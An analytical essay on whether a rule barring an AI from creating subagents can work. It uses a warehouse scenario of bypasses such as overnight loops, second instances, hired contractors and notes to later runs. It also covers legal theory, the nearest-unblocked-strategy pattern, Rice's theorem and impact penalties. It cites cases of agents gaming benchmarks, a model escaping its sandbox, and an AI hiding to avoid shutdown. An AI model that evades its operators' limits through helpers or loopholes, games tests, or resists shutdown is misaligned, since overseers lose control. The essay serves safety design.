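An experimenter changes one setting at a time and lets the mouse learn about the change, for instance over many trials. Going left becomes the better choice if the cheese is now usually on the left. It also becomes the better choice if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it did not choose. A mouse that is after the cheese switches to going left in both cases.

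The experimenter finds out what the mouse is after by cutting causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so position mattered to it only as a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting altogether. From a full set of such results, an algorithm identifies the mouse's move as a decision and the cheese as its utility, meaning the outcome the decision aims at. The proof that the algorithm is correct assumes, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change, but real mice and contractors do not.

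If an experimenter changes a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The frozen policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts after training.

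Applying these verdicts to the clause gives nearly the reverse of what one would expect. The clause forbids training the dispatch policy at 11:00, within the processor budget, because training creates an agent for a few hours, but it permits the finished policy to send out trucks all night because no agent is involved. The stock-reordering job fails the test, as the thermostat does, because it would go on entering 50 even if the supplier changed its form so that entering 50 cancelled 50 boxes. The warehouse AI would have written a different rule in that case, so the job and the AI together are an agent, but the AI existed before the job did. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, and that a search for goal-directed behaviour should usually include the creation process. A clause about what the AI creates, however,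 has to be applied to the product alone.

### Same goal, same agent

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm also attributes decisions to the same agent when they serve the same utility. This works well for an AI that assigns one truck at 10:00 and another at 15:00, both to keep deliveries punctual, since nobody would call that AI two agents.

The algorithm works badly when two agents want the same thing. In one test case, a person and a robot share a utility, but only the person knows exactly what it is. The algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this output incorrect and hope to fix the algorithm, possibly by adding a condition on how one agent's decision rules may depend on each other.

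Until someone repairs it, a clause built on the algorithm would not cover the subagent that designers worry about most, one with the same goal as the restricted AI. A second instance that schedules deliveries all night would not count as a new agent, because it serves the same utility as the first. A contractor who mends the loading door for a wage serves a different utility, so the AI would be adding an agent by hiring one. A designer could add that two systems with the same goal are separate if they run separately, but the clause would then depend on counting instances, which has the same difficulties as a ban on copies.

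The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model is. In actor-critic training, one component (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward of each. Suppose the critic predicts 8 for truck A and 5 for truck B. The actor's goal is the highest prediction, so it picks A. The critic's goal is accurate prediction, so if the real reward is 6, it scores −(6 − 8)² = −4. In a detailed model, the algorithm finds two agents with different goals. In a coarser model without the critic, there is one agent, which pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. A warehouse AI that trains its dispatch policy this way has therefore created one agent or two, depending on the model, which matters if its operators allow it to create only one. A model of the whole warehouse with a single variable for "how the orders get scheduled" will show one agent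 both before and after 17:50, however many helpers the AI has started.

The algorithm can also miss agents. Kenton and colleagues describe a case with two agents, where the first agent's choice directly affects only the second's utility, and the first benefits through what the second then does. The algorithm wrongly classifies the first agent's choice as an ordinary event. The agreement between the warehouse AI and the depot's AI could have this form if the warehouse AI does the depot's daytime scheduling only because the depot's AI will do the warehouse's at night.

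### Planning, and using information

Armstrong worked on the problem before either of these definitions existed, and both of his attempts concern subagents directly. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, his best idea was that subagents are "reactive intelligences with planning abilities", which could be detected because they would cancel the effects of disturbances. A meteor on its way to Earth should have a large influence on the future, but a capable agent would remove that influence by diverting the meteor.

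Armstrong saw two problems with this. First, whatever "reactive" means in the rule, the AI can build subagents that do not react in that way. If the operators test for subagents by closing a road at 22:00 and watching whether the trucks take another route, the AI can write a night loop that ignores closed roads and still delivers most of the orders. The second problem involves an alien agent on an asteroid that will optimise the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. If the AI builds nothing, the alien corrects every disturbance, so the AI appears to have a powerful subagent. Building a subagent makes the alien stop. Armstrong used this deliberately far-fetched example to argue that without a definition of "agent", nobody can write an exception that keeps the alien out of the test.

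He later looked at the information that a subagent uses. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of 100 doors, and opening one door seals the others. Somebody will announce the right door, but only after Clippy goes to sleep. Clippy can program a simple robot to act in its place. The robot would succeed 1% of the time if it opened a random door and 100% of the time if it listened to the announcement. The gap measures how much the robot decides for itself, and picking one door in 100 takes about 6.6 bits of information.

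Armstrong then put a guard in front of the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to see where the guard is standing, and an unarmed robot has to talk its way past. So the more powerful its tools, the less information a robot needs. Money can also reduce the information needed in the warehouse. If the AI hires a separate truck for every possible address, nothing has to choose routes overnight. Armstrong hoped to use such examples to calibrate a scale, from a robot with a fixed action up to one that Clippy controls completely, but thought that the approach would probably fail without something more. The stock-reordering job ranks near the bottom of that scale because each check uses only one bit (whether the count is below the threshold), yet that is enough to buy stock at 03:00. The route solver takes in far more information when it reads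 ten addresses at 14:00, and that run is harmless.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale based on prediction rather than information. It scores how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it optimises a particular utility function than by guessing at random. Because real agents make mistakes, the hypothesis covers every level of competence, and for each level it assumes the most random behaviour that would achieve it.

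Their mouse sees on which side the cheese lies and goes there 80% of the time. The best-fitting model predicts the right direction with probability 0.8, so its average log-probability is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure ignores direction. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would fix this.)

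The measure suits the clause better than the others do in one respect, because it is relative to a particular goal. The operators could measure how far something the AI sets up pursues the AI's own goal. But a cut-off would be hard to choose, because scores add up over decisions, so a system that makes more of them can score higher. Suppose the stock-reordering job checks the shelves 24 times a day, each check has a single right answer, and the job always chooses it. It scores 24 × 0.69, or about 16.6. A contractor who makes five two-way decisions and gets 80% of them right scores about 1, so by this measure the job's one-line rule is about 17 times as goal-directed as the contractor.

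Easy goals also lower the score. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that cross a small grid towards a target area beside a cliff. As they widened the area, the best policy scored lower on goal-directedness towards it, because many other policies would also have reached it. A night dispatcher whose only aim is to deliver each parcel within a month would therefore score close to zero. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment and measuring the results, which is possible for software in a simulator but hardly for a human contractor.

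MacDermott and colleagues say that a system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which variables the observer measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes reveals little. A system may also look aimless because nobody measured the thing it is pursuing, so they advise treating a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

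### Every verdict needs a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. Someone has to make a choice before checking each of these four conditions, and the four choices together make up the reference frame.

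The boundary around the stock-reordering job could include one line of text, that line and the scheduler that runs it, or the supplier as well. This old problem also arises outside warehouses. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, wrote that even for simple simulated universes there was no accepted formal way to identify which patterns make up one entity.

What counts as the source of an action depends on what the modeller includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds the thermometer from it, and its readings are either correct or incorrect. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only the readings, the thermometer becomes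 the goal.

Any behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if 20 degrees were its goal, and a utility function that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs some principle, such as preferring simple goals, to tell which goals are meaningful. Whether a system adapts also depends on what the observer counts as adaptation. A dispatch table with "bridge closed" as an input gives a different answer when a bridge closes, but the table itself never changes, so it adapts only if a change in output is enough. The second instance of the warehouse AI also runs on frozen weights. It passes Kenton and colleagues' test only if the observer counts what it does after reading about the bridge as a change of policy.

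Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have no mathematical definition of a frame yet, and no formal proof that agency depends on one.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of its argument concerns how finely a goal is specified. A mouse that goes for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse, and its behaviour in one maze fits all of these goals. The contractor in the warehouse would likewise make the same phone calls out of a wish for punctual deliveries or for a wage.

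Another example has two mice in one maze, each able to see the other's choices. If they compete for the cheese, predicting one mouse requires modeling what it believes about the other, including what it thinks the other believes about it. Methods from game theory can solve small versions, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Two depots' AIs that trade orders every day would be a large version of this problem.

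Looking inside the system may not decide the unclear cases either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because the networks and tasks were artificial and, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the classifiers may have been the wrong kind. Bush and colleagues did read a Sokoban agent's planned moves from its internal activity, but they had to guess beforehand what to look for, and knowing the planned moves is not enough to determine their purpose.

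### What the five hardest cases get

These are the verdicts when an observer applies each definition in the most natural way to the five cases that cause the most trouble.

| What the AI sets up | Orseau and colleagues: does a goal predict it better? | Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt? | Armstrong: does it react and plan? | MacDermott and colleagues: how goal-directed is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
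| 2. Stock-reordering job | About even odds | No, but the job and the AI together would | It reacts but doesn't plan | Highly, towards the stock level |
| 5. Frozen dispatch policy | Yes, if it is large | Generally no, but its training would | It reacts, and may plan | Highly, if it dispatches well |
| 7. Second instance | Yes | Yes, but it is the same agent if it has the same goal | Yes | Highly, towards the AI's goal |
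| 8. Note for a later run | No behaviour to predict | No | No | Not at all |
| 10. Human contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on which goal the observer tests |

The definitions all classify the contractor and the second instance as agents, as most people would have done without them. None of them classifies the note as an agent. The later run that reads the note is an agent, but the operators start that run themselves. Yet the note can still let work exceed a limit. If the AI writes at 17:55 "you still have 600 processor-hours of yesterday's scheduling to finish", the next day's run may use them, and a task that the operators meant to cap at 1,000 hours gets 1,600. The definitions give different answers about the reordering job and the dispatch policy, the two cases where a designer most needed help.

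### The clause needs a relation

Even if someone found a definition that classified every system correctly, it would have to classify the second instance the same way at 13:00, when the instance keeps to the operators' limits, and at 17:50, when the instance runs under an account with no stopping time and is a bypass. The contractor, too, is the same person when mending a door at 15:00 and when assigning trucks at midnight.

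A designer could reply that the account and the clock are part of the system. The verdict then depends on them, and it no longer matters whether the thing is an agent.

The clause has to pick out a relation between three things: whatever the AI sets up, the AI's goal, and the limits the operators placed on pursuing that goal. In these definitions, being an agent is a property of one thing, so making the definitions more precise would not show whether that relation holds. Similarly, measuring someone's age more precisely doesn't tell you whether they are older than a sister whose age you don't know.

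Two of the definitions capture part of what it means to work for the AI. MacDermott and colleagues' score can measure how far something pursues the AI's own goal, but it also picks out people who have nothing to do with the AI, such as a sales manager who has wanted punctual deliveries for years. Kenton and colleagues' experiments can exclude such people by changing the AI's goal, say from fast delivery to cheap delivery, and checking whether the thing in question changes too. The reordering job would change, because the AI would have written a different rule, while the sales manager would go on as before. Something that pursues the AI's goal and also depends on it in this way could reasonably count as working for the AI.

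This candidate handles the reordering job and the dispatch policy without anyone deciding whether they are agents. But nearly everything useful the AI does also passes the test, including the route solver's run at 14:00 and the harmless second instance at 13:00. To separate these from the bypasses, the clause has to mention the limit of 1,000 processor-hours and the 18:00 stop, neither of which is part of the theory of agency.

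Agency might still be useful in one way, to distinguish a lasting effect, such as trucks driving tomorrow on today's schedule, from continuing work. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not draw this distinction well, because neither a printed schedule nor a frozen dispatch policy would adapt, even though only the policy keeps making new assignments. The plain description "keeps taking in new orders and acting on them" does at least as well, though it also covers a thermostat.

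### Could a better definition come?

A formal definition could decide the unclear cases, and work since 2018 gives some reason to expect one that does. Kenton and colleagues handled the case of a rock that blocks a pipe by accident, which the earlier method could misclassify. MacDermott and colleagues replaced a yes-or-no answer with a degree, and did not need the variables sorted by hand first. Rajcic and Søgaard mention another method that first estimates what a system is capable of and then how far it uses that capability for a given task, which might keep the method from mistaking weak agents for aimless ones. Abel and colleagues think the building blocks for a precise theory of frames already exist.

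A definition of agency that depends on a frame can still be used in a rule. Speed depends on a frame too, and police can enforce speed limits because everyone agrees to measure speed relative to the road. Legislators or designers could likewise fix a frame for agency by specifying the variables, the boundary and the weights. Two observers would then agree on whether a thermostat is an agent.

Two difficulties would remain. First, an AI that knows the official frame can build things that fall just outside it. Armstrong makes this objection about subagents that do not react in the listed way, and it applies to any fixed list, though less strongly if the AI is not looking for loopholes. Second, even a perfect verdict on what counts as an agent would leave out the operators' limits.

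A definition of "works on the AI's behalf" would help more than a better definition of "agent", and nothing in this literature rules one out. It would have to handle the contractor, who may want only the wage and would stop working when the payments stopped. On a strict reading, the contractor is pursuing a private goal and not working on the AI's behalf, even though the trucks still leave at midnight.

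## Why not draft the ban broadly, or patch each gap?

A designer could broaden the ban until it covers every known bypass, or keep it narrow and add a patch whenever a new bypass turns up. Broader wording also forbids harmless work, and patches still leave gaps. Lawmakers have always had both problems, but gaps matter more with an AI that compares many plans and picks the best one the wording permits.

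The broadest ban would combine all the earlier clauses and forbid creating any agent, optimizer, process, copy or organisation, or recruiting any person or system. It would cover every bypass among the ten cases, but it would forbid all ten at any hour, including the renaming script. It would also forbid phoning a plumber, because that recruits a person.

### Why rules miss their purpose

The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), which imagines a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but may or may not forbid bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart wrote that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and that human invention keeps adding to these cases. In a ban on creating agents, a second instance of the AI falls in the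 core, while the stock-reordering job falls in the penumbra.

A more exact definition can make a rule worse. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, supposes that all past cases concerned four-wheeled things that people use on land and that can carry a person. If a ban on vehicles in a park used that definition, it would let helicopters land there and keep wheelchairs out.

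The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses Fuller's examples. One is a working military truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer prefers another, a station's rule against sleeping, which is aimed at homeless people but also covers a passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train. People can argue about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, but the passenger is certainly asleep, so the rule clearly applies even though the result is silly. Similarly, the second instance at 13:00 is certainly an agent, so the ban covers it even though it does no harm.

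Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), which summarises the theory in his book *Playing by the Rules*, explains why rules in general forbid too much or too little. A rule replaces its purpose with a general feature that usually goes along with it. If the purpose is to have only responsible drivers on the road, a minimum age of sixteen excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. DeCew, reviewing the book, notes that Schauer doesn't regard such rules as defective. A bad fit only raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule.

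The designer could instead tell the AI the purpose and leave out the feature. Lawyers call this a standard. Schauer contrasts a police officer who may ticket only people driving faster than 55 miles per hour with one told to "ensure safe driving". A standard for the warehouse might be "do nothing that defeats the purpose of your limits", which would forbid the solver's overnight loop and permit the second instance at 13:00.

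Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires.

To apply the warehouse standard, the AI has to know why the operators chose 18:00, and they may never have put their reason into words. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the general rule behind it. For example, someone may see the need for human approval only after a software agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

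The AI would also be judging its own case. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI could justifiably permit an exception if it understood a rule's function and knew that everyone concerned would agree. Schauer defends the opposite policy for some legal systems, where accepting a bad result can be better than letting judges or police officers rewrite a rule to reach what they think, perhaps mistakenly, is the best outcome. His argument is strong in the warehouse case if the operators set the limits because they distrust the AI's judgement, but much weaker if they only wanted the computers free in the evening.

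One compromise lets the AI use the rule's purpose to forbid itself more than the wording does, but never less. Schauer observes that an official who admits a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign seems to claim less authority than one who extends the sign to bears and pigs. The reverse holds for an AI that interprets its own restrictions, because narrowing a rule gives it more freedom. Under the compromise, the AI would refuse to start the overnight loop, which the wording permits, and would still need permission for the harmless second instance.

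### What a search does to a gap

Armstrong wrote in 2016 that an imperfect definition of a subagent simply gives an AI an excuse to create one just outside the definition. Much depends on how the AI chooses, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans for the evening, 100 of them are bypasses, and the clause catches 99 of those. An AI that picks a permitted plan at random would pick the remaining bypass about once in 9,901 evenings, or 27 years. Without the clause, it would pick a bypass about once in 100 evenings, so the clause works well.

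Now suppose the AI compares all the permitted plans and picks the one that delivers the most orders. Plans that stop at 18:00 deliver at most 900. Bypasses deliver up to 1,000, because scheduling continues all night, and the one the clause missed delivers 950. The AI chooses that bypass every evening, starting with the first. The clause has reduced deliveries by 50 orders without making a bypass any less likely. It would have worked only by catching every bypass that delivers more than 900 orders, so the 99% figure gives very little assurance.

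Many systems fall in between and look at some of the possible plans before choosing. Suppose the AI draws permitted plans at random and takes the best one it draws, and every bypass beats every honest plan. Its chance of choosing a bypass is then as follows.

| Plans drawn | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 (some repeated) | Almost 100% | 64% |
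| Every permitted plan | 100% | 100% |

A clause that works for years can therefore stop working when the operators upgrade the AI, although nobody has changed a word of it.

Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy." Its article of that name describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They extend the penalty to any drug that the AI administers by force, so it plans to build an external system to administer the heroin. Once the penalty covers machines, it plans to pay humans to do it, and after the next patch it plans an advertising campaign. Armstrong's subagents appear partway through this chain, as a way around a rule that covers only the AI's own actions.

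*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why an AI's replacement for a banned behaviour tends to resemble the original. The AI attempted the banned behaviour because it scored highly, and similar behaviours probably score highly too.

Arbital lists three conditions for the pattern. The AI must be searching for something that serves its goal, its options must be too varied for anyone to check them all, and it must lack a complete account of what people value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is a way of playing the centre. Chess fails the third because a program can recognise a won game exactly and needs no patches to define winning.

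A commenter on the Arbital page agreed with the reasoning but expected few sensible people to build an AI that maximises a written goal minus a list of exceptions. He saw the pattern as a reason to abandon that design. The reply was that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway. The disagreement matters for the warehouse because an AI that reads "create no other agents" as a request, and tries to do what the operators meant, is not looking for a gap. The clause matters most when the operators cannot rely on the AI to do this.

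Krentsel and colleagues collect recent cases in which automated search found the gap. One agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The benchmark produced them in a predictable way, so the program kept only the starting number and regenerated them. Nobody had thought it necessary to require that a store keep what its clients give it. In another case, an optimizer had to balance the work among the sub-networks ("experts") of a large model, and it improved its score by giving some of them no work.

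According to Krentsel and colleagues, an agent can produce results like these without intending to deceive. It revises its program many times against a fixed test, and each score reveals more about what the test rewards. Human programmers may do this less because they share context that the written requirements leave out. But Arbital notes that when a law closes off a profitable strategy, people often move to a similar one that barely complies.

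### No exact test for every program

No test that predicts what a program will do can be both general and exact, so testing each thing the AI builds may not remove the clause's need for a definition.

Fred Cohen, who did early research on computer viruses, proved in the 1980s that no perfect virus detector can exist. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) shows that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. *Cure of Computer Viruses* presents the core of the argument as a contradiction. Suppose someone has a perfect virus detector. A programmer can write a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the detector calls it a virus, it does nothing, so it isn't one. If the detector calls it harmless, it infects other programs. Either verdict is wrong, so the detector isn't perfect. The same argument rules out a perfect test for overnight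 scheduling, because a programmer can write a program that sends out trucks at 03:00 only if the test has said that it won't.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is more general. It covers any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. What a program computes means which outputs it gives for which inputs. No test can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. The difficulty also arises with programs that don't examine their own test. For example, a program could look for an odd perfect number (a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3) and send out a truck when it finds one. A test that could always tell whether such programs send a truck would settle whether an odd perfect number exists, a question mathematicians have worked on for centuries.

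The theorem allows exact answers for particular programs, and most of the warehouse's scripts are easy to understand. It also doesn't stop anyone from metering processor time or shutting a program down at 18:00, since neither requires a prediction. Some properties can be checked for every possible input. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so someone can certify that it always adds correctly, although this doesn't cover its power consumption or timing.

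A frozen dispatch policy is finite too, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input. But if each order includes a 100-character message using 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages, too many to test. None of these results applies to the human contractor, who isn't a program.

### A test that refuses when in doubt

A test can also approve only programs that are certain to be harmless and refuse all others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, suggested a similar test in 2008 for a different problem. An AI that predicts people in great detail might run simulations that are themselves persons. To avoid this without defining a person, he proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that may fail to recognize some nonpersons but must never classify a person as a nonperson.

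For the warehouse, the test could require that a program runs on the warehouse's own computers, counts towards the budget, can write to only one folder, cannot send messages or start other programs, and has an end time before 18:00 that the operating system enforces. Nobody has to decide whether the program is an agent. The renaming script, the route solver at 14:00 and the forecaster all pass.

The solver's loop, the stock-reordering job and the frozen dispatch policy all fail the test because they have to send orders to somebody. The second instance fails for the same reason, even at 13:00. A company, a contractor or another firm's AI must also fail, because the test cannot be used to examine them. The note for a later run must fail too, because its effect depends on what that run does with it.

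False alarms can use up a lot of staff time. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 programs a month, 10 of them are bypasses, and the test refuses those 10 along with 300 harmless ones. About 97% of the refusals are mistakes. If an operator spends five minutes on each refusal, that takes almost 26 hours a month, and an operator who has found nothing wrong with the last thirty may not check the next one carefully. Cohen (1984) concluded that imprecise protection against viruses made systems less and less usable over time, and that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time. Still, people have used imperfect virus scanners every day since, and isolating a script that renames files does little harm.

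The guarantee also holds only if its assumptions are true. If even one program is wrongly judged harmless, a search will find that gap. A proof that a program cannot send messages relies on a description of the machine, which may be wrong. Krentsel and colleagues recount that in July an OpenAI model under evaluation exploited an unknown flaw in the service that supplied its sandbox with software packages. It reached the internet from an environment that the evaluators had assumed was isolated.

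### A list of approved actions

Arbital recommends the reverse of a ban, in which the AI keeps to a set of approved strategies instead of everything that nobody has yet forbidden. In the warehouse, the list might contain five entries:

- the renaming script
- the route solver, for up to 100 processor-hours a day and ending by 18:00
- one retraining of the forecaster each week
- rebooking requests to one named firm, on a fixed form
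- notes about customers' addresses, also on a fixed form

A rule can instead list what the AI may do without asking and require it to get permission for anything else. The AI would then have to ask before using a new kind of bypass, whereas under a ban it could use the bypass until somebody wrote a patch.

The entries still need careful wording. "Run the route solver", with no limits, would permit the loop at 17:50. "Run a Python script" would permit nearly all the software on the list of ten cases, and "send messages to drivers" would let the AI ask one of them to take over the dispatching at night. The approach therefore suits an AI with a few narrow jobs much better than it suits a programming assistant, because much of the assistant's work is writing and running new programs.

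Kaplow's analysis helps to decide what belongs on the list. If writing an entry takes two hours and answering a request takes five minutes, an entry starts to save time after 24 requests. The weekly forecaster reaches that number in about half a year. Founding a company is better left to a single decision by somebody who has the details.

Requiring permission also lets an AI search for a request the operator will wrongly approve, instead of a loophole in the rule's wording. Suppose an operator wrongly approves one bad request in 100, and the AI may rephrase and resubmit it as often as it likes. After 69 attempts, the chance of at least one approval is 50%. To prevent this, operators would have to record refusals and treat a reworded request as the same request, which again requires deciding what counts as the same thing.

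### "Directly or indirectly"

Statutes and contracts often forbid doing something "directly or indirectly". Someone who sells a bakery and promises not to compete with the buyer, directly or indirectly, cannot open a rival shop in a brother's name. Adding this phrase to a ban on creating agents still does not cover the night contractor. The phrase does more when it applies to the limits on what the agent itself may do, as in "do nothing through others that you may not do yourself".

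*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an airline policy that prohibits changing a basic economy ticket but leaves unclear whether an agent may cancel the ticket and book a new one, which achieves the same result in two permitted steps. The paper treats this as a loophole in the policy, not as a mistake by an agent that uses it. A ban on changing the ticket "directly or indirectly" would close the loophole by forbidding the two steps together, but it would also make it unclear whether a customer could cancel in March and book the same route in May.

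Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to separating bypasses from harmless delegation.

| What the AI sets up | Cautious test | Approved list | "Directly or indirectly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Renaming script | Passes | Permits | Permits |
| 2. Stock-reordering job | Refuses | Ask first | Depends on whether the limits cover purchases at night |
| 3. Route solver | Passes at 14:00, refuses the loop | Permits at 14:00, ask for the loop | Permits at 14:00, forbids the loop |
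| 4. Demand forecaster | Passes | Permits weekly retraining | Permits |
| 5. Frozen dispatch policy | Refuses | Ask first | Permits until 18:00 |
| 6. Another firm's AI | Refuses | Permits rebooking, ask for the rest | Unclear, because nobody can count that firm's processor time |
| 7. Second instance | Refuses | Ask first | Permits at 13:00, forbids overnight |
| 8. Note for a later run | Refuses | Permits the fixed form | Unclear if the note passes on unfinished work |
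| 9. Company or haulier | Refuses | Ask first | Forbids scheduling at night |
| 10. Human contractor | Refuses | Ask first | Forbids the night dispatcher, permits mending a door |

It also covers the agreement between the two depots' AIs, because each would be getting the other to do its scheduling during hours when it isn't allowed to work. An approved list would forbid the agreement only if such exchanges were left off the list, and the cautious test can't be applied because there is no program to examine.

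Before they can use the phrase, the operators have to restate their limits. "Stop at 18:00" forbids the AI to do anything after that time. Taken literally, the AI may then have nothing done after 18:00 either, so a backup that finishes at 18:01 breaks the rule. The operators would have to name the activities, for instance "no scheduling and no purchases after 18:00". This takes some work, but it also settles whether the stock-reordering job is allowed, which no definition of an agent could do.

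"Indirectly" is a standard, with the drawbacks that Kaplow describes. In law, a court can decide afterward what the word meant, and the threat of a penalty keeps many people from coming close to a violation. In the warehouse, the AI decides at 17:50 and the operators may not look at the records until morning. That delay is acceptable for a delivery route, which they can change, but not for a five-year lease.

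The hardest word to interpret in the clause is "through". Suppose the AI may not schedule trucks after 18:00, but the warehouse's night manager may do so at any hour. At 17:55 the AI sends her a list of three orders it had no time to assign, and she assigns them at 19:00. She might not have done so without the list. If that counts as scheduling through her, the AI cannot even hand over unfinished work at the end of the day. If it doesn't count, the AI can leave all the evening's orders unassigned and send her the list every day.

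## Could the rule limit influence through others instead of their creation?

A rule can limit how much an AI changes the world, by any route, without mentioning agents. Armstrong suggested this in *The subagent problem is really hard*. An AI under such a limit could still build subagents, but they could not do much, because whatever they did would count against the AI's own limit. In the warehouse, people would have to judge how much a reordering script had changed, but not whether it is an agent. Armstrong warned that the approach might not be robust, since subagents could exploit any hole in the definition of "not having much influence", and in 2020 he described a large one.

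### Putting a price on change

Designers apply the limit as a penalty, called an impact measure, which they subtract from the AI's reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most proposals:

reward = R(s) − λ × d(s, b)

Here R(s) is the task reward in world state s, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s is from b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

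*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines for measuring side effects in small grid worlds. With the starting state as the baseline, a robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it, because an eaten dish is a change from the start. An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the AI had never done anything, but it fails in another grid world, where a robot earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing on that turn, so the robot is penalized once for lifting the vase and has no reason to put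 it back.

Krakovna and colleagues measured distance by relative reachability, the average loss in the AI's ability to reach other states:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and reach(s, x) is how easily the AI can get from s to x. In the simplest version, reach is 1 if the AI can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Suppose the warehouse has 100 possible states and the AI could reach all of them if it did nothing. If crushing one pallet puts 20 states out of reach, the penalty is 0.2, and if crushing three puts 50 out of reach, it is 0.5.

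Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of auxiliary goals, and called the method attainable utility preservation. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the AI could collect for goal i if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterwards. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the AI's reward becomes

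R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Say there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 20 and 10 if the AI does nothing. Scrapping a forklift leaves 6, 20 and 8, so the penalty is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. With λ = 0.67, the AI loses 0.67 × 6/40, or 0.10. Buying a second forklift might raise the values to 14, 20 and 12, and it would cost the same 0.10.

Turner and colleagues gave an example of why a penalty might need to cover gains in an AI's capability as well as losses. In it, an AI predicts its own shutdown and could hide in the factory. Hiding would leave it able to achieve far more than it could when switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

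The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designers care about. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. But the robots in those tests could only move in four directions or stand still, so they couldn't build anything.

### Build a helper, then do nothing

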